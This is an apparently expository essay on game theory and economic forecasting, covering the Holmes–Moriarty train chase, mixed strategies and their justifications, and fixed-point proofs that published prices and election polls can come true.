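Suppose Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability *c*. If Moriarty goes to Dover, he meets Holmes there with probability 1 − *c*, so his average payoff is 100(1 − *c*). If he stops at Canterbury, his average payoff is 100*c* − 50(1 − *c*), or 150*c* − 50. If Moriarty knows *c*, he will choose the station with the higher average payoff.

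| Holmes's chance of getting off at Canterbury | Moriarty's average at Dover | Moriarty's average at Canterbury | What Moriarty gets if he knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −50 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Holmes wants to make the larger of Moriarty's two averages as small as possible, so he sets them equal. Setting 100 − 100*c* equal to 150*c* − 50 gives 250*c* = 150, so *c*, the chance that Holmes gets off at Canterbury, is 0.6 and Moriarty averages 40. If Holmes tossed a fair coin instead, Moriarty would always go to Dover and average 50.

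Moriarty's odds follow in the same way. If he goes to Dover with probability *d*, he averages 100*d* − 50(1 − *d*), or 150*d* − 50, when Holmes stays on to Dover, and 100(1 − *d*) when Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when *d* is 0.6, and the average is again 40. Moriarty can therefore guarantee himself an average of 40 and Holmes can hold him to it, so the value of the game is 40.

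If both men use these odds, they meet at Dover 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and at Canterbury 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), or 48% altogether. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time and gets off safely at Canterbury 36% of the time. As a check, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100 × 0.48 − 50 × 0.16 = 40.

Holmes wants to reach the Continent, but he goes to Dover only 40% of the time. If reaching it were worth 100 to him instead of 50, he would go to Dover only a third of the time, because Moriarty would go there more often.

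The payoffs are used to compare gambles, so they must also reflect how the men feel about risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed a theory of expected utility to do this. On their figures, Holmes is rather reckless. He is indifferent between staying safely in England and a gamble with two chances in three of reaching the Continent and one in three of death, because two thirds of 50 equals one third of 100. The zero-sum assumption requires Moriarty to be indifferent between the same two prospects. I don't think the exact figures matter much, because other payoffs with the same pattern would change the odds but not the method. For example, Sakai doubts that Holmes would certainly die in a meeting, since he is skilled in Japanese martial arts. If a meeting were worth only 50 to Moriarty, both 60% figures would become two thirds.

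In a footnote, the book describes Holmes as "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria, and recalls Morgenstern's earlier suggestion that the journey is unnecessary because the loser could be determined beforehand. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, finds this extraordinary. Holmes has a 48% chance of dying only until the men draw lots, and afterwards he is either alive or dead. Carter takes the footnote as evidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not fully absorbed their own theory, and advises Holmes to insist on playing the game out. The first half of the footnote may only be a joke. But Carter is right about the second half, since nobody at Victoria can name the loser before the lots are drawn.

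The same footnote faults Conan Doyle for letting Holmes win completely when the odds "are definitely in favor of Moriarty". By the book's own figures, Holmes survives 52% of the time. The odds favour Moriarty only in the sense that his expected payoff of 40 is above 0, the value the book assigned to Holmes's being alive in England. Conan Doyle's ending is also the most likely of the four outcomes, at 36%.

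### Why a rational player would randomize

This solution has a well-known difficulty. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. Then Holmes averages −40 whether he gets off at Canterbury or stays on to Dover, so he also averages −40 with any lottery between them. He has no reason to use the 60% lottery, or any lottery at all, and could choose his station for any reason. Moriarty likewise has no reason to use his odds if Holmes uses the 60% lottery. But if they stop using these odds, they no longer have a reason to expect them from each other. The economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser press this objection in a 2002 article on the same train chase.

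According to Leonard, von Neumann argued in 1928 that a player who draws his choice from an urn protects himself against being found out, because even he does not know what he will draw. This argument applies if Moriarty may discover how Holmes decides. In the table above, a definite plan and the 60% lottery both give Holmes −40 against a Moriarty who sticks to his odds. If Moriarty sees through Holmes's method, the definite plan gives −100, while the lottery still gives −40. The objection treats Moriarty's odds as fixed, but Morgenstern's Moriarty adjusts to whatever he foresees. So the better Moriarty is at foreseeing Holmes's plans, the stronger Holmes's reason to randomize.

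However, this protective argument relies on the game being zero-sum. Suppose Moriarty wants only to kill Holmes and doesn't care where Holmes goes if he escapes, so that his payoff from either escape is 0. Holmes's own payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium Holmes now has to make Moriarty indifferent between the stations, so he gets off at Canterbury with probability one half. But the odds that protect him whatever Moriarty does are still 60%, because they depend only on Holmes's own payoffs. Against Moriarty's equilibrium strategy, both odds give Holmes an average of −40, but only the 60% odds guarantee it. It is hard to see why he should use the equilibrium odds. Most economic conflicts are of this kind, with interests that are opposed but not exactly opposite.

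Sakai objects that the men meet only once. He cannot imagine a gifted detective drawing lots at such a moment, and prefers Conan Doyle's ending, in which Holmes makes a bold choice and sticks to it. He cites Keynes's remark that people often act from "animal spirits" instead of weighing probabilities. This describes Holmes fairly but is weaker as advice to him, because a lottery hides his choice as well on one journey as on a hundred. If anything, a single encounter gives Moriarty less chance to learn Holmes's habits. An observer would need repeated journeys to see the 60%, and Glasner may have had this in mind when he allowed mixed strategies only for repeated encounters. But probabilities can sensibly guide a single decision too, as when someone insures their only house against fire.

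Two later replies do not need the urn. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi gave one in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973). He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons known only to that player. For example, Holmes might get a small extra payoff *h* from Canterbury, which is positive on days when he dreads the sea crossing and negative on days when he doesn't, and is equally likely to be anything between −5 and 5. Moriarty gets a similar extra payoff *m* from going to Dover. Each knows his own extra payoff but only the range of the other's.

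With Moriarty going to Dover with probability *d*, Holmes prefers Canterbury whenever *h* is more than 150 − 250*d*. With Holmes getting off at Canterbury with probability *c*, Moriarty prefers Dover whenever *m* is more than 250*c* − 150. These two conditions fix the probabilities:

*c* = 25*d* − 14.5 and *d* = 15.5 − 25*c*.

The solution is *c* ≈ 0.596 and *d* ≈ 0.604, so Holmes gets off at Canterbury if *h* is above about −0.96 and stays on otherwise. He never chooses at random, and he strictly prefers his choice except at the exact boundary. But Moriarty can't see *h*, so he can only predict that Holmes will get off at Canterbury with a probability of about 60%. If the moods are ten times weaker, *c* and *d* become 0.5996 and 0.6004. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games the equilibrium probabilities are the limit of such behaviour as the private differences shrink to zero, a result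 now known as purification.

This removes the complaint that nobody has a reason to follow the odds, but it gives a strange picture of Holmes, who settles a matter of life and death by how he feels about the sea. He does so because the weightier considerations balance, and they balance only if Moriarty's moods have the right distribution and Holmes knows it.

The Israeli-American mathematician Robert Aumann interprets the odds as the opponent's beliefs about what a player will do, not as a description of the player's own behaviour. Holmes picks a station, and the 60% is Moriarty's degree of belief that Holmes will pick Canterbury. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) that if two players both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know what the other believes, then their beliefs must form an equilibrium.

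If Moriarty is 70% sure that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, he does better to stop there himself, with an average payoff of 55 against 30 for going on to Dover. Holmes knows what Moriarty believes and that he is rational, so he is certain that Moriarty will stop at Canterbury, and it is rational for Holmes to stay on to Dover. But Moriarty knows all this, so he can't be 70% sure that Holmes will get off at Canterbury. Moriarty's two choices have equal average payoffs only if he is exactly 60% sure, and only then can Holmes know his reasons without being able to predict his choice.

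I find this the most convincing of the replies, but it offers Holmes no advice, since either station is a best reply, and it doesn't explain how two strangers come to know each other's beliefs. It also changes the meaning of the 48%. A Moriarty who has decided on Dover thinks he has a 40% chance of meeting Holmes there, and one who has decided on Canterbury thinks he has a 60% chance. Only an observer who knows what both men believe, but not what either has decided, would put the chance at 48%.

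### How much of Morgenstern's claim survives

Morgenstern's contradiction depends on each man foreseeing which station the other will choose. If each foresees only the odds of the other's choice, both can be right and both can make their best replies, even though their interests are opposed. The endless chain of guesses ends with each man choosing one of the stations with a probability of 60%. Morgenstern's 1944 book with John von Neumann therefore shows that he was wrong to think people with opposed interests cannot be in equilibrium while foreseeing each other correctly.

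He was right about the stronger kind of foresight. If Moriarty foresees how Holmes's lot will fall, he is always at the right station and gets 100, whatever odds Holmes uses. If Holmes foresees this too, the original contradiction returns. The lottery is an arbitrary resolution, and Morgenstern had argued that a man with perfect foresight would foresee those. The 1944 solution works because it drops the assumption that anybody can foresee the lottery's result. Likewise, Harsanyi's version works only if Moriarty cannot foresee Holmes's moods, and Aumann's only if he cannot foresee Holmes's decision.

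The equilibrium that remains is also weaker than Hayek's, because however the lots fall, one of the two men will wish he had gone to the other station. It is an equilibrium only in the sense that neither could have chosen better beforehand. Muth's farmers similarly had expectations that were right on average and wrong in most years, but a farmer who is wrong by a few pence has much less to regret than Holmes.

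Morgenstern's complaint about demi-gods is also weaker here, because Holmes and Moriarty need not trace the effects of their choices through an entire economy. But each must know the other's payoffs, including his attitude to risk, and trust that the other knows his.

The solution does not carry over easily to the economy as a whole, which was Morgenstern's real subject. Von Neumann had already found in 1928 that in a game with three players, two can often combine to win at the third's expense. He could calculate what each possible pair would win, but the rules of the game did not determine which pair would form. He suggested treating each player's chance of getting into the coalition as two thirds. John Nash later proved that every finite game in which players act separately has an equilibrium if they may randomize. But many games have several equilibria, and the probabilities each player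 should assign to the others' moves then depend on which equilibrium they all expect.

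## Proofs that a published prediction can come true

Morgenstern attacked economic forecasters before he attacked economic theory. He wrote his 1928 book while at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service claimed to predict turns in the business cycle from three curves, labelled A, B and C. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern objected that an economy was too complex to show such regular patterns. He also thought that better curves would not help, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

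In the wheat market described earlier, a ministry that publishes a price forecast of 100 turns out to be right. The farmers' reactions make this forecast true and any other false. So although people react to forecasts, their reactions don't necessarily make the forecasts false.

Morgenstern supported his claim with the train chase. The chase is a poor analogy for a published forecast, because farmers, unlike Moriarty, gain nothing by making a prediction false.

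### False predictions that come true

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect, in which a prediction that would otherwise fail comes true because people believe it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the example of an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and by the next day the bank has failed. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

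Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of these workers were unemployed after the First World War and could not join a union, so they took jobs from employers whose workers were on strike. The unionists then cited this as proof of their claim. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because it had virtually disappeared in the industries whose unions later admitted Black workers.

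Merton's case is a problem for anybody who judges a theory by its successes, but it is no evidence that correct forecasts are impossible. Merton mentioned the forecasts Morgenstern had in mind only in a footnote, where he called them "suicidal" prophecies. Other writers have found the same phenomenon and given it other names. For example, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, mentions Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

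Accounts differ on where the economists who published proofs in 1954 found the problem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, treats their proofs as a response to the literature that Merton started. But when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani defended their proof in 1965, they cited Morgenstern's 1928 book as the origin of the difficulty. Herbert Simon, who also published a similar proof in 1954, remarked in his introduction that he had learned of the issue from a 1944 work by Hayek, according to Perdomo (2025) in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Hayek knew Morgenstern's writings well, so Simon may have got the problem indirectly from Morgenstern, though that is a guess.

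### A market with a published price

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, took the market for a typical commodity as their example. Suppliers decide how much to produce according to the price they expect. Their expectation depends on the price *P* that a forecaster has published, and on how far they believe it. The quantity they produce then determines the price *p* that buyers pay. If the equations for these steps have a solution, they combine into one,

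*p* = *R*(*P*),

where *R* is the reaction function. A correct public prediction is a number *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*.

In the wheat market, 100 is the correct prediction only if farmers fully believe the ministry. Now suppose they only half believe it. Left to themselves they would expect last year's price of 120, and after an announcement they expect the average of 120 and *P*. The price, which is 150 minus half of what they expect, is then

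*R*(*P*) = 150 − ½(60 + *P*/2) = 120 − *P*/4,

and the correct prediction is 96. Farmers who read 96 expect 108, and the price is 150 − 54 = 96. A ministry that overestimated its reputation and published 100 would see a price of 95. As Palacio-Vera points out, there is a different correct prediction for every way in which suppliers might form their expectations.

The correct private prediction is still 90, so the same theory of the market gives three different predictions, depending on whether the forecaster publishes and how much farmers believe him.

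### Brouwer's theorem

To address whether every market has a correct public prediction, Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved in 1911. The theorem applies to a set that is closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its own edge and does not go on for ever, and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Brouwer proved that if a continuous function (one with no jumps) takes each point of such a set to a point of the same set, it has at least one fixed point.

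A single price needs only the simplest case, which has a short proof. Let the possible prices run from *a* to *b*, with both ends included, and let *R* be a continuous function whose values also lie between *a* and *b*. Define

*g*(*P*) = *R*(*P*) − *P*,

the amount by which the actual price exceeds the published one.

1. If the forecaster publishes the lowest possible price, *a*, the actual price cannot be lower, so *g*(*a*) ≥ 0.
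2. If he publishes the highest possible price, *b*, the actual price cannot be higher, so *g*(*b*) ≤ 0.
3. Because *R* is continuous, *g* is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function cannot get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero.
4. So *g*(*P*\*) = 0 for some *P*\* between *a* and *b*, which means that *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*.

On a graph with the published price along the bottom and the actual price up the side, correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The curve *R* starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so the two must meet somewhere.

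Forecasting several quantities at once requires Brouwer's full fixed-point theorem. A pollster who predicts the shares of three parties chooses a point in a triangle, because the shares must add up to 100%. Each party's share may depend on all three published numbers, so the crossing argument for a single number cannot be applied to each party separately. But the triangle is closed, bounded and convex, so if voters' reactions have no jumps, at least one combination of shares will prove correct when published.

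### What the proof assumes

The range of outcomes has to be bounded. If landlords read a forecast of next year's rent and always ask for 10 more than the forecast, then *R*(*P*) = *P* + 10 and no forecast can be right. But tenants have limited money, so the rent stops rising when it reaches the most that anyone can pay, and a forecast of that maximum comes true. Prices and percentages usually have such limits, so this condition is easy to satisfy, though the prediction that comes true may be extreme.

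The proof also depends on the shape of the range of possible predictions. Suppose a newspaper predicts the busiest hour at a swimming pool that never closes. If swimmers try to avoid the crowd by coming an hour after the predicted time, every prediction is an hour too early. The proof fails here, even though the swimmers' reaction has no jumps and the day has only 24 hours, because the hours form a circle, which has no lowest or highest point to start from.

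Continuity is a much more doubtful assumption. It rules out a market in which a forecast of 99 does not alarm farmers but a forecast of 99.01 makes half of them plough up their fields. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, and the election example below shows when a jump matters.

A forecaster who wants to use the theorem also has to know *R*. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct number exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Palacio-Vera regards this as a severe limitation, because knowing *R* means knowing every equation in the market, including the one for how far suppliers believe forecasts. He adds that markets are attractive largely because they work without any authority collecting so much information. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when forecasts must be statistically correct under uncertainty, a correct prediction may not exist,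 even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Finally, Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a correct private prediction is possible. If a ministry cannot predict the price of wheat when farmers expect 120, it cannot predict the price after publishing a forecast of 120. They concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events already arise in private prediction, and that publication adds little to them. This directly answered Morgenstern, who had said that publication alone made correct prediction impossible.

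Palacio-Vera accepts the conclusion for only some kinds of behaviour. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that with enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is. With trackers, a correct public prediction may be possible even when a private one is not. For example, an observer of Merton's bank might be unable to tell whether the depositors will panic. But if they all believe whatever he announces, he will be right whether he predicts a panic or predicts none, so his credibility matters more than his theory.

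### Simon's election

Simon applied the same theorem to polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. A published poll may move voters towards the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect). A vote share must lie between 0% and 100%, so as long as the vote responds to the poll without jumps, at least one figure would prove correct if published.

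For example, suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll. If a pollster publishes *P*, the vote is

*V* = 55 + *a*(*P* − 50),

with *V* stopping at 0 and 100. A poll showing a tie has no effect. The number *a* measures how strongly voters react to a lead, and it is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect. Setting *V* equal to *P* and subtracting 50 from both sides gives *P* − 50 = 5 + *a*(*P* − 50), so the correct poll is

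*P*\* = 50 + 5/(1 − *a*),

as long as *a* is no more than 0.9. When *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1, the vote reaches its upper limit and the only correct poll is 100.

| Voters' reaction (*a*) | Vote if the pollster publishes 55 | Correct poll |
|---|---|---|
| Strong underdog effect (−1.5) | 47.5 | 52 |
| Underdog effect (−0.4) | 53 | about 53.6 |
| No reaction (0) | 55 | 55 |
| Bandwagon effect (0.2) | 56 | 56.25 |
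| Stronger bandwagon effect (0.5) | 57.5 | 60 |

The pollster's private prediction is 55 in every row, and publishing it makes it wrong unless voters ignore polls. The error is small when voters react weakly. Experiments and field studies can measure how strongly voters react to real polls.

With a strong underdog effect, publication can change the winner. If the pollster publishes 55%, so many voters desert the leader or rally to his opponent that the leader loses with 47.5%. If the pollster instead publishes the correct figure of 52%, the leader wins with 52%.

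If a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a poll, and a poll showing a tie changes nothing, an underdog effect can never make a correct poll name a different winner. Any poll that shows him below 50% raises his vote above 55%. A bandwagon effect can do it, but only if each point in the poll moves the vote by more than a point. If each point moves the vote by 1.2 points, a poll of 25% is correct, because 55 + 1.2 × (25 − 50) = 25. Polls of 0% and 100% are also correct, because the vote stops at those limits. The pollster can then choose the winner by choosing which correct poll to publish. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon set out to show that a published prediction can be accurate, but an accurate prediction can still change the outcome.

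### An election with no correct poll

Now suppose that the candidate's supporters turn out in large numbers if the poll shows him level or behind, but many stay at home if it shows him ahead. He gets 55% of the vote if *P* is at most 50, and 45% if *P* is above 50. No published figure can be correct, even if the pollster knows exactly how everyone will react, so Morgenstern's claim is true of this election.

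On the graph, the curve can cross the diagonal without touching it only because it jumps downward. If voters instead followed the bandwagon, giving the candidate 45% after a poll of 50% or less and 55% after any higher poll, polls of 45% and 55% would both be correct.

Under a pure bandwagon effect, a correct poll always exists, however abruptly voters react. Consider the polls that the vote equals or exceeds, so that *R*(*P*) ≥ *P*. A poll of 0 is always one of them. Let *s* be the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Since a higher poll never lowers the vote, *R*(*s*) is at least as large as each of these polls, so *R*(*s*) ≥ *s*. For the same reason, *R*(*R*(*s*)) ≥ *R*(*s*), so *R*(*s*) is also one of these polls and cannot exceed *s*. Therefore *R*(*s*) = *s*, and a poll of *s* is correct. Every possible forecast can fail only if voters react against forecasts, and do so abruptly.

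In the example, every supporter who stays at home does so at exactly the same point, but real supporters would probably become complacent at different points. If the vote falls evenly from 55% after a poll of 48 to 45% after a poll of 52, a poll of 50 is correct. If the same fall happens between polls of 49.9 and 50.1, a poll of 50 is still correct, but publishing 50.02 would give the candidate 49%. For a pollster with an ordinary margin of error, a steep reaction is therefore nearly as bad as a jump, although the theorem covers only the steep reaction. Perdomo removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose among predictions at random.

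### Whole voters and smooth curves

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables. The number of voters is always whole, so the curve in Simon's graph should be a row of separate points, which can cross the diagonal without any point lying on it.

Even a mild reaction to a poll can make every exact prediction wrong. In an election with 1,000 voters, for example, suppose 551 would support the candidate if there were no poll. The pollster predicts a whole number of votes, *P*, and because of an underdog effect the candidate gets 551 − 0.4(*P* − 500), rounded to the nearest vote. The candidate gets 537 votes if the pollster publishes 536, and 536 if he publishes 537. Every other number is wrong as well, so Aubert was right that Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee an exactly correct prediction here.

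But the prediction is wrong by one vote in a thousand. The pollster can take the fixed point of the smooth curve, about 536.4, and publish the nearest whole number. Rounding changes the prediction by at most half a vote and the result by at most another half vote, and the reaction to the rounded figure changes the result by at most |*a*|/2 votes. The total error is at most 1 + |*a*|/2 votes, which is trivial in a large electorate unless voters react very sharply to the prediction. Aubert's objection is much stronger for a committee of five, or for the traffic office that can announce only "jammed" or "clear". The traffic office could avoid the problem by publishing the expected number of cars.

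The dispute resurfaced in 1998, when the cosmologist John Barrow wrote to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book *Impossibility* and thought that he had missed the point about self-consistent prediction. Barrow is right about a single choice, but the theorem can apply to the average result of a vote. A poll can change the probability that each person votes for a candidate, and that probability can vary smoothly even though each person either votes for the candidate or doesn't. If 1,000 people vote independently and each is about equally likely to choose either candidate, a candidate's total typically differs from its average by about 16 votes, so no pollster could promise to predict the exact count.

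Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish any fact, even that something is possible. He thought the proof was redundant too, because experience had already shown that published election predictions sometimes come true. Simon answered his critics in the journal *Inquiry* in 1982 and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

The proof shows that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions change without jumps as the forecast changes and the outcome has limits. The objection that mathematics cannot show whether voters or farmers meet these conditions is correct, since only observation can, but it does little to weaken the proof. The objection that the proof is redundant is partly right, since one widely believed forecast that came true would refute Morgenstern's claim that any such forecast must fail. But a poll may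 come true because nobody paid attention to it or because the pollster was lucky. The theorem covers cases where people believe the forecast and act on it, including elections that have not yet taken place.

Another 1982 article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, criticized the approach more broadly. It argued that Simon's proof does not rest mainly on its mathematics, and that Simon treated people's reactions to social knowledge as a disturbance to allow for, like friction in a machine, when they are a normal part of social life. The objection has some merit, because a reaction function describes how people respond to a forecast, but people can also learn how the forecaster arrives at it. If voters discover that a pollster always adjusts his figures for the underdog effect, they may respond differently to the same figure, which changes *R*. The theorem also applies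 to the new *R*, but the pollster now has to find it. The objection therefore concerns what a forecaster can know about people who study him, not whether a correct prediction exists.

### Buck's endless corrections

The philosopher Roger Buck discussed Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem in 1963. He started from a regress in which the forecaster adjusts for people's reaction, they react to the adjusted forecast, and so on. This regress had persuaded people that correct public predictions were impossible. Buck argued that a correct prediction is possible if the adjusted predictions converge to some value, because the forecast then ends up matching people's reaction to it.

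In their reply, *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this an "admittedly tempting" mistake. In their theorem, the forecaster solves *R*(*P*) = *P* before publishing and then publishes once, so there is no sequence of failed predictions.

In the election example with an underdog effect of −0.4, a pollster who publishes each result as his next poll will publish 55, 53, 53.8 and 53.48, approaching the correct poll of about 53.57. With the stronger underdog effect of −1.5, he will publish 55, 47.5, 58.75 and 41.875, and his errors will keep growing. By Buck's criterion, the second election has no correct prediction, but a published poll of 52 would be correct.

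Convergence matters to a forecaster who doesn't know *R* and has to find the correct prediction by trial and error. But Grunberg and Modigliani had claimed only that a correct prediction exists, and that doesn't require convergence.

### What a successful prediction proves

Buck's article began a debate among philosophers about reflexive predictions, meaning those that affect their own success. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec 2011) traces how philosophers have defined the term. They settled on George Romanos's 1973 definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates or spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Romanos took this to mean that, in the right conditions, spreading the prediction is sufficient to bring about the event.

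Kopec thinks the sufficiency requirement is too narrow, because hardly anything is strictly sufficient for a social event. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, so Smith has a better than 99.9% chance. But if an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not meant to vote will turn out for Jones. Jones then leads by nine and has a better than 99.9% chance. The announcement almost completely reverses the odds but doesn't guarantee the result, so the prediction is not reflexive under the sufficiency requirement. Kopec therefore calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if spreading it changes the probability of the event.

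He then asks how much a successful prediction of this kind supports the theory behind it. Suppose that three people, A, B and C, vote for X or Y by tossing coins. An analyst's theory is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction private and X wins, the result supports her theory, because X's chance of winning is ¾ if A votes for X and only ¼ if A votes for Y. Statisticians call the ratio of these two chances, here 3, the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

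| What happens if she announces that X will win | Chance that X wins if the theory is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | ¾ | ¼ | 3 |
| B votes for X, and A and C still toss coins | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for Y and otherwise toss coins | ¾ | 1 | ¾ |
| A tosses first and tells the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for X and otherwise toss coins | 1 | ¼ | 4 |

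Depending on how people react, the same successful prediction can be stronger evidence for the theory than before, weaker evidence, or evidence against it. If the announcement guarantees the event whether or not the theory is true, the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence. Merton had warned that a false prophet will cite the outcome as proof that he was right. Kopec's cases go further, because even an honest analyst who knows that her announcement had some effect cannot correct for it without knowing what the effect was. He admits that the cases are unrealistic and does not try to show how often anything like them occurs in social science.

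Kopec's argument implies that Grunberg and Modigliani's method can yield correct forecasts without showing whether the theory behind them is right. Suppose the ministry publishes 100 and the price of wheat is 100. This fits the theory that *R*(*P*) = 150 − *P*/2, but it also fits the theory that farmers ignore the ministry and the price is always 100, or that *R*(*P*) = 200 − *P*. All three theories give a price of 100 when the ministry publishes 100, so even a perfect record of correct forecasts would never show which is right. The ministry would learn more about the market from a wrong forecast. If it published 120, the price would be 90 on the first theory, 100 on the second and 80 on the third.

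## Proofs about finding the correct published prediction

A forecaster who does not know how people will react can look for the correct prediction by trial and error, publishing each result as the next forecast. This method fails in Simon's election when each extra point in the published poll lowers the candidate's vote by a point and a half. A pollster who starts with 55 moves further from the correct poll of 52 each round. In the eighth round the vote reaches 100, and the published polls then alternate between 100 and 0 forever.

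### When repeated forecasting settles down

The vote in that election is *V* = 55 + *a*(*P* − 50), and the correct poll *P*\* satisfies the same equation with *P*\* on both sides. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*V* − *P*\* = *a*(*P* − *P*\*).

Each round therefore multiplies the pollster's error by *a*. With *a* = −1.5, a poll that is 3 points too high is followed by one that is 4.5 points too low, then one that is 6.75 points too high. The polls approach the correct one only if *a* is strictly between −1 and 1. At −1, they alternate between too high and too low by the same amount.

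A correct prediction is stable if forecasts that start near it move towards it. The condition for stability is the same for a curved reaction function, except that *a* is the slope of the curve at the correct prediction, and the forecaster has to start close enough for a straight line with that slope to approximate the curve well.

A pollster can do better by moving only part of the way towards each result. If he moves a fraction *θ* of the way, each round multiplies his error by 1 − *θ*(1 − *a*). With *a* = −1.5, any positive fraction below 0.8 shrinks the error towards zero, and 0.4 removes it in one round. He publishes 55, sees a result of 47.5, moves down by 40% of the gap and arrives at 52, the correct prediction. But choosing the fraction requires knowing roughly how strongly voters react. He could estimate this from two polls and their results if the voters and their reactions stayed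 the same, which is unlikely when elections are years apart.

Adjusting the poll in small steps does not overcome a strong bandwagon effect. In the earlier case with three correct polls, 0, 25 and 100, a poll of 26 produces a vote of 26.2, so even a small step towards the result leads away from 25. Polls that start above 25 climb to 100, and polls that start below it fall to 0. The pollster ends up with a correct poll, but his starting point determines who wins. The same problem arises for AI systems that predict events their own predictions influence.

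### Forecasts in a market that repeats

Farmers sow every year, so a market gives the forecaster more chances to learn than an election does. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, divided markets whose producers expect last year's price into three cases. The swings in price continue unchanged when *a* equals −1, grow when *a* is below −1, and die away when *a* is between −1 and 0. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, a history of the subject, Ezekiel credited the idea to Umberto Ricci, Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz, who worked it out independently in 1930.

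Devletoglou (1961), in *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium*, and Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's problem with stability in mind. Rothschild added a public forecast to the cobweb market. According to Palacio-Vera, if the market is stable and the forecast is perfect, the price swings less and less and converges to equilibrium, but if the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether suppliers believe the forecast fully or only partly.

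In the wheat market, for example, suppose that farmers expect the average of the ministry's forecast and last year's price of 120. The equilibrium price is 100.

| Year | Price with no forecast | Price when the forecast is always correct | Price when the forecast is always 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 96 | 95 |
| 2 | 105 | 100.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 99.84 | 99 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 100.03 | 99.2 |

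Correct forecasts make the market settle faster than it would without them. If forecasts are always 5 too high, the price settles at about 99.17. This fits Rothschild's finding, but the finding is less serious than it sounds, because in this market an error of 5 leaves the price less than one penny from equilibrium.

To produce the column of correct forecasts, the ministry has to publish a different number each year, and to calculate each number it has to know exactly how much weight farmers give its forecast. Farmers who saw the ministry get the price right every year would also have no reason to keep only half believing it.

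### Imitators and avoiders

Palacio-Vera assumes instead that the forecaster does not know how people form expectations or how far they believe him. People learn from their own mistakes. In each period they compare the share of others they expected to act in a certain way, *Z*, with the actual share, *Y*, and correct a fraction *α* of the error:

*Z* (next period) = *Z* + *α*(*Y* − *Z*).

Suppose that drivers choose between two equally good roads and all want the emptier one ("hermits", in Palacio-Vera's terms). Suppose also that 40% take the northern road when drivers expect, on average, that 60% will. If drivers correct their whole error, they expect 40% the next day, so 60% take the northern road, and its share of the traffic swings between 40% and 60% forever. If they correct three quarters of the error each day, they expect 45% the next day and 52.5% the day after, and the traffic settles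 towards an even split.

Adding "trackers", who want to go where the others go, weakens the swings. If the two groups are equally large, their reactions cancel and the traffic does not depend on what people expect. If everyone is a tracker, the expected share always comes about, so on average there is no error to correct and any expectation can last.

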